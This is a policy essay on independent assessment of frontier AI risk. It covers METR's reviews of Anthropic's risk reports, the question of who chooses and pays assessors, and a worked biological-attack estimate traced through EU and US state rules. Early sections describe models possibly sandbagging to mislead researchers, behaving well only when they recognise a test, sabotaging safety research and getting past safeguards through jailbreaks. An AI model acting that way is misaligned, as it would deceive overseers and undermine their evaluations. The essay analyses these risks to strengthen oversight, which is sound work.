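METR also thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out the problem of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability could behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, and Anthropic had relied heavily on its alignment tests.

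METR also found that Anthropic had not explained some of its ratings of how complex the model's actions would have to be to cause harm. The unexplained ratings mainly concerned sabotaging safety research and poisoning training data. METR wrote that existing models could conceivably carry out such sabotage if the company took no precautions at all.

Some smaller disagreements were also about reasoning rather than test results. Anthropic had argued that pretending to be weak would rarely serve a misaligned model, because people give weak models less to do. METR pointed out that a model might do so to mislead researchers about the longer-term trend while waiting for a better opportunity. Anthropic had also treated the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) as a sign of limited ability, but METR thought the two were almost unrelated.

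METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It gave weight to experience with earlier models and to the limited abilities of Opus 4. Both were sensible reasons in 2025, but as models become more capable, the argument from limited abilities gets weaker and the objections about hidden motives and test awareness remain at least as strong.

Anthropic's redactions were small and covered technical details of training and data filtering, differences between model generations, and the status of internal research. METR had read the redacted passages and judged their removal justified, but it asked Anthropic to summarise how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models. Anthropic added some detail, though METR could not directly verify the underlying estimates of computing power.

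Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes. METR's understanding, which it describes as informal, was that the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions.

### How the later reviews went

In March 2026, METR (2026) published its review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR had again seen the unredacted text. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was again about the alignment tests. Besides the problem of test awareness, METR noted some low-severity misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, and inferred that they might have missed more.

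METR said it accepted the conclusion with more confidence because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before a release would not have had that evidence.

Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions. METR recommended the earlier review to readers because it covers the report as METR first received it. Publishing both reviews is good practice because readers could not have seen from the final one alone which weaknesses Anthropic fixed after an outsider pointed them out.

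In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on the danger of models automating AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic again planned changes, and METR issued an updated review. In the update, METR noted that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal test suites and a survey of how employees used the models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic but did not judge whether the company was right to withhold it.

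The October review was much less extensive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The veto still matters because readers might never have heard of the review if Anthropic had blocked it. METR expected different terms in future, since it had agreed to this work before Anthropic announced employee-like access.

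By then Anthropic had become less confident. In its September system card, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. METR had accepted "very low" six months earlier for a different, weaker model, so the change does not prove METR wrong. In hindsight, though, METR's warning that the tests might be missing something looks sounder than its agreement with the rating. The ratings are also hard to assess because nobody has said how much more likely a catastrophe is at "low" than at "very low".

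Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, remains a problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, compares figures from recent system cards. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected something it did. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema credits Anthropic with a real effort to measure awareness, but objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour. METR had raised much the same doubt about Opus 4 a year earlier.

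### A disagreement about a threshold

The reviews of November 2026 concerned a more specific claim about the threshold in Anthropic's framework for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

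In the public version of its August report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

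Both descriptions are true of 1.97, but a reader of the public version would probably have concluded that the threshold was some way off, and only someone with the private version could have corrected them.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk. But it doubted how Anthropic had applied its own early warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

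METR had far better access for this work than for the October review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

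Bot Mutiny reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

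METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, that is 80% of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. This favours Anthropic's view that it had not yet crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted material, concluded from the same report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

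No one can settle the question from the numbers, because two is well inside the interval and the answer also depends on which earlier period is the baseline. What Anthropic's policy requires in such a case is partly open to interpretation. A compliance auditor would face the same difficulty, since whether a company has followed its framework can depend on whether it has crossed one of the framework's thresholds.

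Anthropic did not immediately adopt METR's view. Cotra reports that the company said in an early November filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it released Mythos 5.2 without declaring the threshold met, and Mowshowitz strongly objected to that decision. No law required Anthropic to change its conclusion or explain why it disagreed.

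### What the public could see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms the important evidence they affected.

Anthropic replied that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because competitors would want details of how a company speeds up its research, and publishing them could worsen the race that worries METR. But METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers must trust its judgement on an open question as well as its reporting of facts.

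In 2025, METR had less access and Anthropic redacted little. A year later, METR had much better access, but the public saw a smaller share of the important information. The two changes are probably linked, because a company that expects to redact heavily is freer to show an outsider more.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Developers also have reason to worry about the security of the organisations they let in. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

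### How other developers compare

METR's list of updates gives a rough idea of which companies have allowed outside review. From October 2025 to early November 2026, it contains ten reports on a particular company's models, monitoring systems or risk assessments. Seven are about Anthropic, including all five reviews of a company's written risk report, and three are about OpenAI. The evidence on how such reviews work therefore comes largely from METR and Anthropic. The count doesn't show that other companies avoid outside review, because it covers only one assessor and leaves out some of METR's own publications.

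METR has also assessed several developers together. In May 2026 it published its first Frontier Risk Report, based on a pilot that examined loss-of-control risks from models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements. Meta took part even though it had refused to sign the EU Code, so its objection to a standing commitment evidently did not rule out a voluntary assessment.

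Researchers have also begun to compare the companies' documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examines that card alongside four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. It aims to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not to evaluate the models. This method can identify claims that outsiders couldn't check, but not determine whether those claims are true.

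In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes a more basic problem for any rating of the assessments themselves. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark because its training taught it to do well on that benchmark. Cotra supports outside verification but thinks that discussion of auditing assumes more than the science can yet support. She wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that many people can debate what it means.

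## Who chooses and pays the assessor

METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning even though Anthropic had invited it in. A more reluctant developer might invite a more agreeable assessor. Under the laws compared here, an assessor can get the job in four ways.

| Method of selection | Where it applies | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's free choice | California, SB 53; New York, RAISE Act | Not specified |
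| Developer's choice against stated criteria | EU Code, testing before release; Illinois, SB 315 | Not specified in the Code; the developer in Illinois |
| Developer's choice from a state register | California, AB 1405 (compliance audits, from 2029) | The developer |
| Regulator's appointment | EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission |

In the first three rows, the developer chooses the assessor, and the criteria or the register only narrow its options. A large experiment on factory pollution in India provides some evidence on whether it matters who chooses.

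### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, despite strict formal safeguards. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years and required its members to have degrees in relevant sciences. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), when the work cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors can't have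 been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants that owed this kind of audit in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one as a control group. The new system made four changes:

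- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Control plants reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits *back-checks*.
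- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also had the colleges check some control plants, which were still audited under the old system. For particulate matter, auditors reported 93% of control plants as within the legal limit and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it, but the colleges found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings at control plants falsely showed compliance.

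Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the control plants about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The average difference also depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

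The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had its own effect. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other, because a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor if there were no back-checks, and auditors could still attract customers with a reputation for leniency if plants chose their own auditors.

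### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat's old audit system, clients chose freely from a regulator's list of certified auditors, much as they will from California's registry. The auditors had the required degrees but still made up readings. A register can keep out incompetent auditors, but it does little to reduce a competent auditor's incentive to please the client. Illinois's audit has the same weakness, and it lacks Gujarat's limit on how long an audit firm can keep a client.

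Back-checks are harder to transfer, because they need something that can be measured again. Some AI assessments provide that. If an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards stop 90% of attackers, a second team can attack the same version and see whether it gets a similar result. The second team would have to repeat the test many times because, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, a model can give different outputs to the same input. A compliance finding is even easier to check, because it rests on company records.

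A risk estimate isn't based on such a reading. Nobody can visit the developer in the biological example and count the 20 people a year who would try to use its model for an attack. Ten years without an attack would be only weak evidence that the risk is 1 in 560 a year rather than 1 in 110, because the chance of seeing no attack in that time is 98% at the lower risk and still 91% at the higher one.

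A second reviewer could at least work through the same evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing AI developers, suggests having a separate auditor redo an audit with equivalent access, and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions. This would expose a reviewer who had never opened the records of the safeguard tests. But two reviewers can agree about the number of attackers and both be wrong. Paying them for agreement, as Gujarat paid for accuracy, would reward each for guessing what the other would write.

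The experiment also relied on a pollution limit and a regulator willing to enforce it. About a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the study. AI developers face no legal maximum for risk, so a more honest review of their estimates would put less pressure on them than it put on the plants. The false readings in Gujarat stood out because hundreds clustered just below the limit. Nobody could spot a pattern like that among a dozen or so developers, each using its own thresholds.

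The experiment therefore gives the clearest support for having someone other than the developer choose and pay the assessor when the work is a compliance audit or a repeatable test. For risk review, it supports the weaker claim that an assessor who needs the client's goodwill has a reason to be lenient, and that this leniency would be very hard to detect.

### When does a fee become dependence?

The EU Code bars evaluators from being financially dependent on the signatory but does not specify whether accepting a fee counts as dependence. If every fee did, only volunteers and publicly funded bodies would qualify, and many companies could use the exemption for companies that find no evaluator. A more natural reading is that an evaluator is dependent if it couldn't afford to lose the signatory as a client.

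Brundage and colleagues report that other professions typically consider an auditor's independence threatened once one client provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. They suspect that frontier AI may need a higher threshold because it has so few clients. An evaluator paid equally by each client would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15% of its fees, and eleven to keep each below 10%. The drafters expected the Code to cover only 5 to 15 providers, so an evaluator specializing in frontier AI would have to work for much of the industry or earn most of its income elsewhere.

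The size of the share probably matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

An assessor that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it. The assessor needs the developer's cooperation to see the next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this may lead assessors to soften their conclusions. An unpaid organisation that cannot do its research without early access might well be "operationally" dependent under the Code. Psychologists cited in the Gujarat paper also argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it impossible to stay impartial, a concern that applies to any evaluator who spends months among a company's staff.

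Contracts can limit assessors' independence more directly than fees. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. But the contract terms published with it require assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, though the clause does not limit the grounds on which it can refuse approval. An unpaid assessor bound by that clause could be less independent than a well-paid one who is free to publish.

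The developer may also decide what the assessor looks at. The UK AI Security Institute says independence should protect, among other things, the choice of which risks to test. A developer worried about its biological results could hire an excellent evaluator to study cyberattacks instead. The EU Code partly prevents this by requiring outside testing for each systemic risk, but the state laws do not.

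### The case for letting developers choose

Developers have legitimate reasons to want to pick their own assessors. The most serious is security, since some assessors work with models that have no safeguards. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, describes outside access as both a way to strengthen assessments and a source of threats. After incidents during outside cybersecurity tests of its models, OpenAI announced that it would review how it agrees on the tests' scope, internet access, isolation and stopping conditions. A regulator that assigned assessors would have to judge their security as well as their expertise, and a mistake could cause the harm the assessment was meant to prevent.

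Developers can also appoint an assessor faster than the Commission can. Weeks before a release, a company can bring in a team that already knows its systems, while the Commission has to go through several formal steps to appoint one.

Trust also matters, because a company may show a familiar assessor things that no law requires it to show anyone. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat this training, so OpenAI instead invited assessors to criticise its methods and results, a process close to risk review that no law required. The assessors recommended changes over several weeks. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others.

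But OpenAI wanted that criticism, just as Anthropic wanted METR's. The Gujarat sample, by contrast, included plants that would have preferred no scrutiny, and a legal duty matters most for companies like those. Good results from willing developers are therefore weak evidence for letting every developer choose its own assessor.

A regulator could also address the concerns about security and speed while choosing the assessor itself. It could vet a list of assessors in advance, assign one before testing begins, and let the developer object on stated grounds such as poor security or a tie to a competitor. The developer would trust an assigned assessor less and might volunteer less access, so the law would have to specify what the assessor may see.

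### How many assessors are there?

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because dozens of certified firms were available. The supply of AI assessors is much smaller. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had about 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Newcomers such as Accenture have since entered the field, but it is still small.

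Whether this is enough depends on what the law requires. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. One such study a year at each of 15 companies would take about 410 person-weeks, or a year's work for nine people. If each company released three major models a year and each model needed a separate study for each of the Code's four risks, the 180 studies would take about 110 people. These figures are rough, and many tests need far less work than METR's study did. They suggest that the field could review every company thoroughly each year, but would struggle to study every risk in every model as thoroughly.

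Expertise limits the supply of assessors more than headcount does. An expert on deceptive models can't stand in for a virologist, so a regulator assigning someone to judge a biological risk might have only two or three candidates. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the necessary skills and could use the extra income. They also worry that small assessors will turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, so they propose carefully limited legal protection for assessors that follow good practice.

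The shortage of assessors is usually an argument for letting developers choose them, but it is also an argument for letting a regulator choose. METR now goes where companies invite it, while a regulator could send the few available assessors wherever the risk seemed highest.

### Proposed standards for assessors

In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, RAND and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. Transluce promised a new standard for independent evaluations in its launch invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*. That standard, AEF-1, covers evaluators' access, conflicts of interest, freedom to choose their methods, and publication.

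SecureBio has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and states publicly if its access was too limited. It accepts money to cover the costs of some assessments and discloses in each case whether it did. Developers can read its reports in advance and identify confidential information, but they can't remove a result to hide poor performance. If SecureBio leaves something out, it tells readers whether the omission affects its conclusions.

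These are good rules, and they deal with the contract problem better than any of the state laws do. But AEF-1 binds only the evaluators that adopt it, so a developer that dislikes the terms can hire one that hasn't. It would have more force if a regulator adopted it. The EU's AI Office could include AEF-1 in the scoring system it is developing, and California's Government Operations Agency could identify it as a standard under SB 813.

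Brundage and colleagues propose rules that go beyond disclosure. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, and people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before starting. Because so many experts have recently worked for developers, a former employee could still do a narrow technical task under someone else's lead. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for lenient terms. An oversight body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

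The paper also defines four *AI Assurance Levels*, which describe how far readers can rely on an audit. The first matches the best current practice. The second, the near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. A scale like this would help readers, who now see "independently assessed" applied to anything from two days of testing to eleven weeks inside a company. Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI and would gain from more demand for audits, but this gives less reason to doubt the rules on conflicts of interest, which would restrict their own work.

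The paper is more tentative about payment. It lists insurers, customers, industry levies and pools run by regulators as possible alternatives to the developer, but recommends none of them and calls for progress by the end of 2026. Insurers have a financial interest in accurate estimates, but the paper predicts that their role will mainly concern ordinary operational harms rather than the uncertain dangers of developing frontier models. They would therefore be less suited to paying for a review of the attack in the biological example.

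A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would collect the first contributions. This resembles Gujarat's central pool, except that in Gujarat the researchers controlled both the money and the assignments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessment "where appropriate". If the same companies ran the fund and chose the assessors, pooling the money would make assessors less dependent on any one developer but no less dependent on the industry.

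None of the laws passed in 2026 stops developers from paying their auditors directly. A legislature could do so with a levy like the one that funds New York's new AI office, using the money to pay assessors whom the office assigned. This would reproduce two of the four changes made in Gujarat. The office would still need someone to repeat a sample of the assessors' work.

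## One risk estimate followed through the four laws

Take an invented developer whose new model might help someone carry out a biological attack. It expects 20 serious attempts a year to use the model this way. It thinks 5% of them will get past the safeguards, and that 2% of those will then succeed:

20 × 5% × 2% = 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years.

An external evaluator tries to bypass the safeguards and succeeds 25% of the time. Using that figure raises the estimate to 0.10 attacks a year, or one every ten years. The chance of at least one attack in a decade rises from about 18% to about 63%. Suppose too that the developer's framework allows a release only if the estimate is below 0.05 a year. Whether the model can be released then depends on which estimate is used.

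The 0.10 comes from the developer's own formula with one figure replaced. The evaluator has not endorsed it as an estimate of the risk, and nobody outside the company has tested the other two figures. The developer could fairly reply that the figures are connected. If weaker safeguards mostly let in less skilled people, the extra four attackers a year might succeed only 1% of the time. The estimate would then be 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06, which is still above the limit.

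A biological attack with more than 50 casualties falls under all four rules if the model's help goes beyond what people could find elsewhere in a similar form. A large-scale cyberattack that people direct with a model's help would generally fall under only the EU Code.

### Who finds out that the safeguards are weaker

Assume that all four rules are fully in force, as they will be from January 2028.

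| Rule | Did the evaluator have to be there? | Must the developer revise 0.02? | Who learns of the disagreement? | Who could act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, unless an exemption applies | It must take the result into account, but can defend its figure | The AI Office | The AI Office and the Commission |
| SB 53 | No | No | The public, if the developer reports the result | The attorney general |
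| RAISE Act | No | No | The public, if the developer reports the result | The attorney general; the new office could require more disclosure |
| SB 315 | No | No | Probably the compliance auditor; the public, if either report mentions it | The attorney general |

Promises in the developer's framework can change some of the state answers, because the developer has to keep them.

Under the EU Code, the developer can defend its 5% estimate but can't ignore the 25% result. The Code also requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The safety margin must allow for people getting around the safeguards and for how accurate similar assessments have been.

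If the developer argues that real attackers are less skilled than the evaluator and settles on 10%, its estimate becomes 0.04, which is 0.01 below the limit. It would then have to explain to the AI Office why that margin is enough when its previous figure for the safeguards may have been five times too low.

Besides the estimate and the test results, the Model Report must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also compare the risk with the safeguards in place to the risk with the model's abilities fully drawn out. With no safeguards, the example gives 20 × 2% = 0.4 attacks a year. The developer is therefore assuming that its safeguards reduce the risk twentyfold, while the evaluator's result supports only a fourfold reduction. An official who saw both figures could ask the developer to explain the difference.

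If an outside researcher gets the 25% result only after release, the developer may have to reopen the assessment. The Model Report must list foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold, and one might be that more than 10% of attempts get past the safeguards. Even without such a condition, evidence that the assessment is "materially inaccurate" is a ground for updating the report, and the update also requires a new full assessment. Under the Code, this should happen within a reasonable time, with no fixed deadline.

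**SB 53.** If the developer's framework provides for outside testing of the safeguards, the 25% should appear in the summary of results that California requires in the transparency report. If the developer hired the evaluator separately, it could argue that it need only disclose the extent of the evaluator's involvement.

The result also does not count as a critical safety incident that the developer must report to the state. Under all three state laws, such an incident must involve actual harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A safeguard that fails in a test meets neither condition.

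The attorney general could sue over a public claim that the safeguards stop 95% of attackers, but would find it harder to sue over silence. A case that the developer broke its own limit of 0.05 would depend on the framework's wording. If the limit applies to "our estimate", the developer will point out that its estimate is 0.02.

The outcome is almost the same under New York's RAISE Act. The difference is that the New York State Senate text requires detail, which might make the developer explain in advance what it does when an outside test contradicts its own risk estimate.

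**SB 315.** The Illinois auditor would probably find the evaluator's report in the company's records, but would have to raise the disagreement only if the developer had broken a promise about using such results or had misled the public about them. Otherwise, the audit report might just list "external test reports" among the material reviewed.

The Illinois General Assembly added a requirement that developers provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". An outside researcher could then compare a developer's claims across many models, and might notice a safeguard figure that never changes. The public will find it harder to see what the auditor saw, because any unredacted audit report or auditor's working papers that the attorney general obtains are exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

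### When the safeguards are fine and the guess is wrong

Now suppose the evaluator also gets 5%. The developer and the evaluator agree on everything the evaluator tested. But a specialist in terrorism who hears about the estimate thinks that 20 attempts a year is far too low, and that 200 would be more realistic:

200 × 5% × 2% = 0.20 successful attacks a year.

This is four times the developer's limit and twice the figure with the weak safeguards. None of the four laws assigns an outsider to report either comparison.

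The Code comes closest, because it makes the company think about the question. Samwald and colleagues list "the potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among the possible sources of systemic risk. They also suggest expert interviews and panels as ways to gather information, so a conscientious developer might well consult the specialist. But the developer doesn't have to consult her, and if it does, she has no right to see how it used her answer. The external evaluator could also raise the question, though that isn't its job.

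The AI Office can question the figure if it appears in the Model Report. A public authority could give an outsider the task of questioning it only if the Commission chose to appoint experts under Article 92 of the AI Act.

In California and New York, a member of the public could object to the figure of 20 if the developer published it, but neither state requires publication. In Illinois, the auditor would check whether the developer had chosen the number the way its framework described. If the developer had committed in its framework to consult specialists and record their advice, but never called anyone, the auditor should report a deviation. If it called three specialists, heard "about 200" from each, wrote that down and then used 20, the auditor could find that it had complied.

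The untested figure also gives the developer a way to cancel out a test it doesn't like. Go back to the first version, in which the evaluator gets past the safeguards 25% of the time. The developer accepts the result without complaint, then reconsiders its view of the threat and decides that four attempts a year is more realistic than 20:

4 × 25% × 2% = 0.02 successful attacks a year.

The estimate has returned to its original value, and the developer can truthfully say it took the outside test fully into account. In the EU, it would have to justify the four attempts to the AI Office. Under the state laws, nobody is responsible for asking why the number changed the week the test result arrived.

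### Testing an input, checking a process, judging an estimate

The example gives an external evaluator, a compliance auditor and a risk reviewer different things to find.

Testing an input means measuring one of the figures. If the evaluator made 40 independent attempts and ten got through, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 14% to 40%, which excludes the developer's 5%. The evaluator may be more or less skilled than a real attacker, but the two sides would at least be arguing about a measurement. The number of attempts a year is harder to measure. After release, the developer can count the attempts it notices, but it may miss the ones that matter most.

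Checking a process, the compliance auditor's job, usually comes down to records: the developer either ran the test before release or it didn't.

Judging an estimate means asking whether the right figures have gone into the right formula. Suppose the evaluator confirms that 5% of *tries* get past the safeguards, while the developer's formula needs the share of *attackers* who get past them. A determined attacker won't give up after one refusal. If each makes ten independent tries, the share who get through at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The estimate becomes:

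20 × 40% × 2% = 0.16 successful attacks a year.

That is eight times the developer's figure and more than three times its limit. The evaluator's measurement was correct, and an auditor would find that the developer had run every test and obtained every signature it had promised. But the developer misinterpreted the 5%, and someone has to read its reasoning to catch that mistake.

### Should a law require someone to judge the estimate?

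The main argument for such a requirement is that the developer wants to release its model, and no one can test the least certain figures in its estimate. If outsiders examine only the testable figures, the developer can be as optimistic as it likes about the rest. A reviewer can help without knowing the true number of attempts. She can ask where the 20 came from, and might learn that one employee guessed it in an afternoon. She can then report that a figure ten times as high would be just as easy to defend. METR questioned Anthropic about its training in much the same way.

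The argument against is that these judgements may be too uncertain to put into law, because there is no long record of AI-assisted biological attacks to check them against. One competent reviewer might estimate ten attempts a year and another 200. With the other figures unchanged, the first gets 0.01 and the second 0.20, which fall on opposite sides of the developer's limit. If the law made release depend on the reviewer's verdict, the choice of reviewer could decide whether the model is released, and a developer would have a strong reason to hire the first one. The reviewer's signature would also make the estimate look better founded than it is.

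Nuclear regulation offers some evidence on both sides. A *probabilistic risk assessment* estimates how often a reactor would suffer an accident such as core damage. Analysts combine the frequency of events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a flood, with the chance that the plant's defences then fail. Like the AI developer's estimate, the result depends on a chain of estimated figures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has encouraged using these assessments in all its regulatory work since 1995. Companies with a combined licence, which covers both building and operating a reactor, must have one and upgrade it every four years.

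The NRC's regulatory guide *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) describes one way to show that such an assessment is good enough to support a decision. Two engineering societies publish a standard for what an assessment should contain. Qualified peer reviewers compare the plant's assessment with the standard and record its strengths and weaknesses. NRC staff can then skip an in-depth review of the whole assessment and concentrate on the key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns. Companies don't have to follow the guide, but a company that uses another method must still give the NRC a sufficient basis for its findings.

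The peer reviewers therefore tell the regulator where the assessment is weak, and the regulator decides whether the reactor is safe enough. A reviewer of the AI developer's estimate could likewise write that the figure of 20 attempts rests on one person's opinion and that the result depends heavily on it.

The guide also calls for analysts to vary key assumptions "both individually and in logical combinations". In the AI example, raising the safeguard figure alone to 25% gives 0.10 attacks a year, and raising the number of attempts alone to 200 gives 0.20. Changing both gives 1.0, a result that a developer would miss by varying each assumption separately.

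In the guide, the NRC calls extensive peer review "particularly important" for unusual hazards, where analysts have little collective experience. It treats this lack of experience as a reason for more outside scrutiny, which is nearly the opposite of how the argument against a mandate treats uncertainty.

But peer review ran into trouble with newly developed methods, which the 2009 version of the standard neither defined nor set requirements for. According to the NRC's *RG 1.200, Revision 3* (2020), a staff briefing, this gap made the staff's review of some fire-protection applications inefficient and led to a "loss of confidence" in peer review of new methods. Almost every method for estimating AI risk is new, so this is the sceptics' best support from nuclear experience. The NRC responded by endorsing requirements for reviewing new methods. Greg Bowman, an NRC official, told the agency's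 advisory committee that letting companies use peer review to adopt such methods was a key element of the revised guide.

The comparison has limits. Engineers have failure records for pumps and valves, but an attacker would study the safety system and look for a way around it. Reactor owners' groups and other industry bodies developed and applied the nuclear peer review process, so it isn't a model of independence. It works partly because the NRC has staff who read the results and can demand more.

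Even so, the uncertainty seems a good reason not to make a reviewer's number binding, but a much weaker reason not to require a review. A law could have the reviewer list the most important assumptions, describe the evidence for each, and show how much the estimate changes when they do. The reviewer could do this without knowing how many attackers there are. A competent review should have caught the confusion between attempts and attackers, and the convenient drop from 20 attempts to four. It would be most useful in the EU, where the AI Office already receives the estimate and can question it. The state laws give no agency a comparable role for models that developers release to the public, so the review might go unread.

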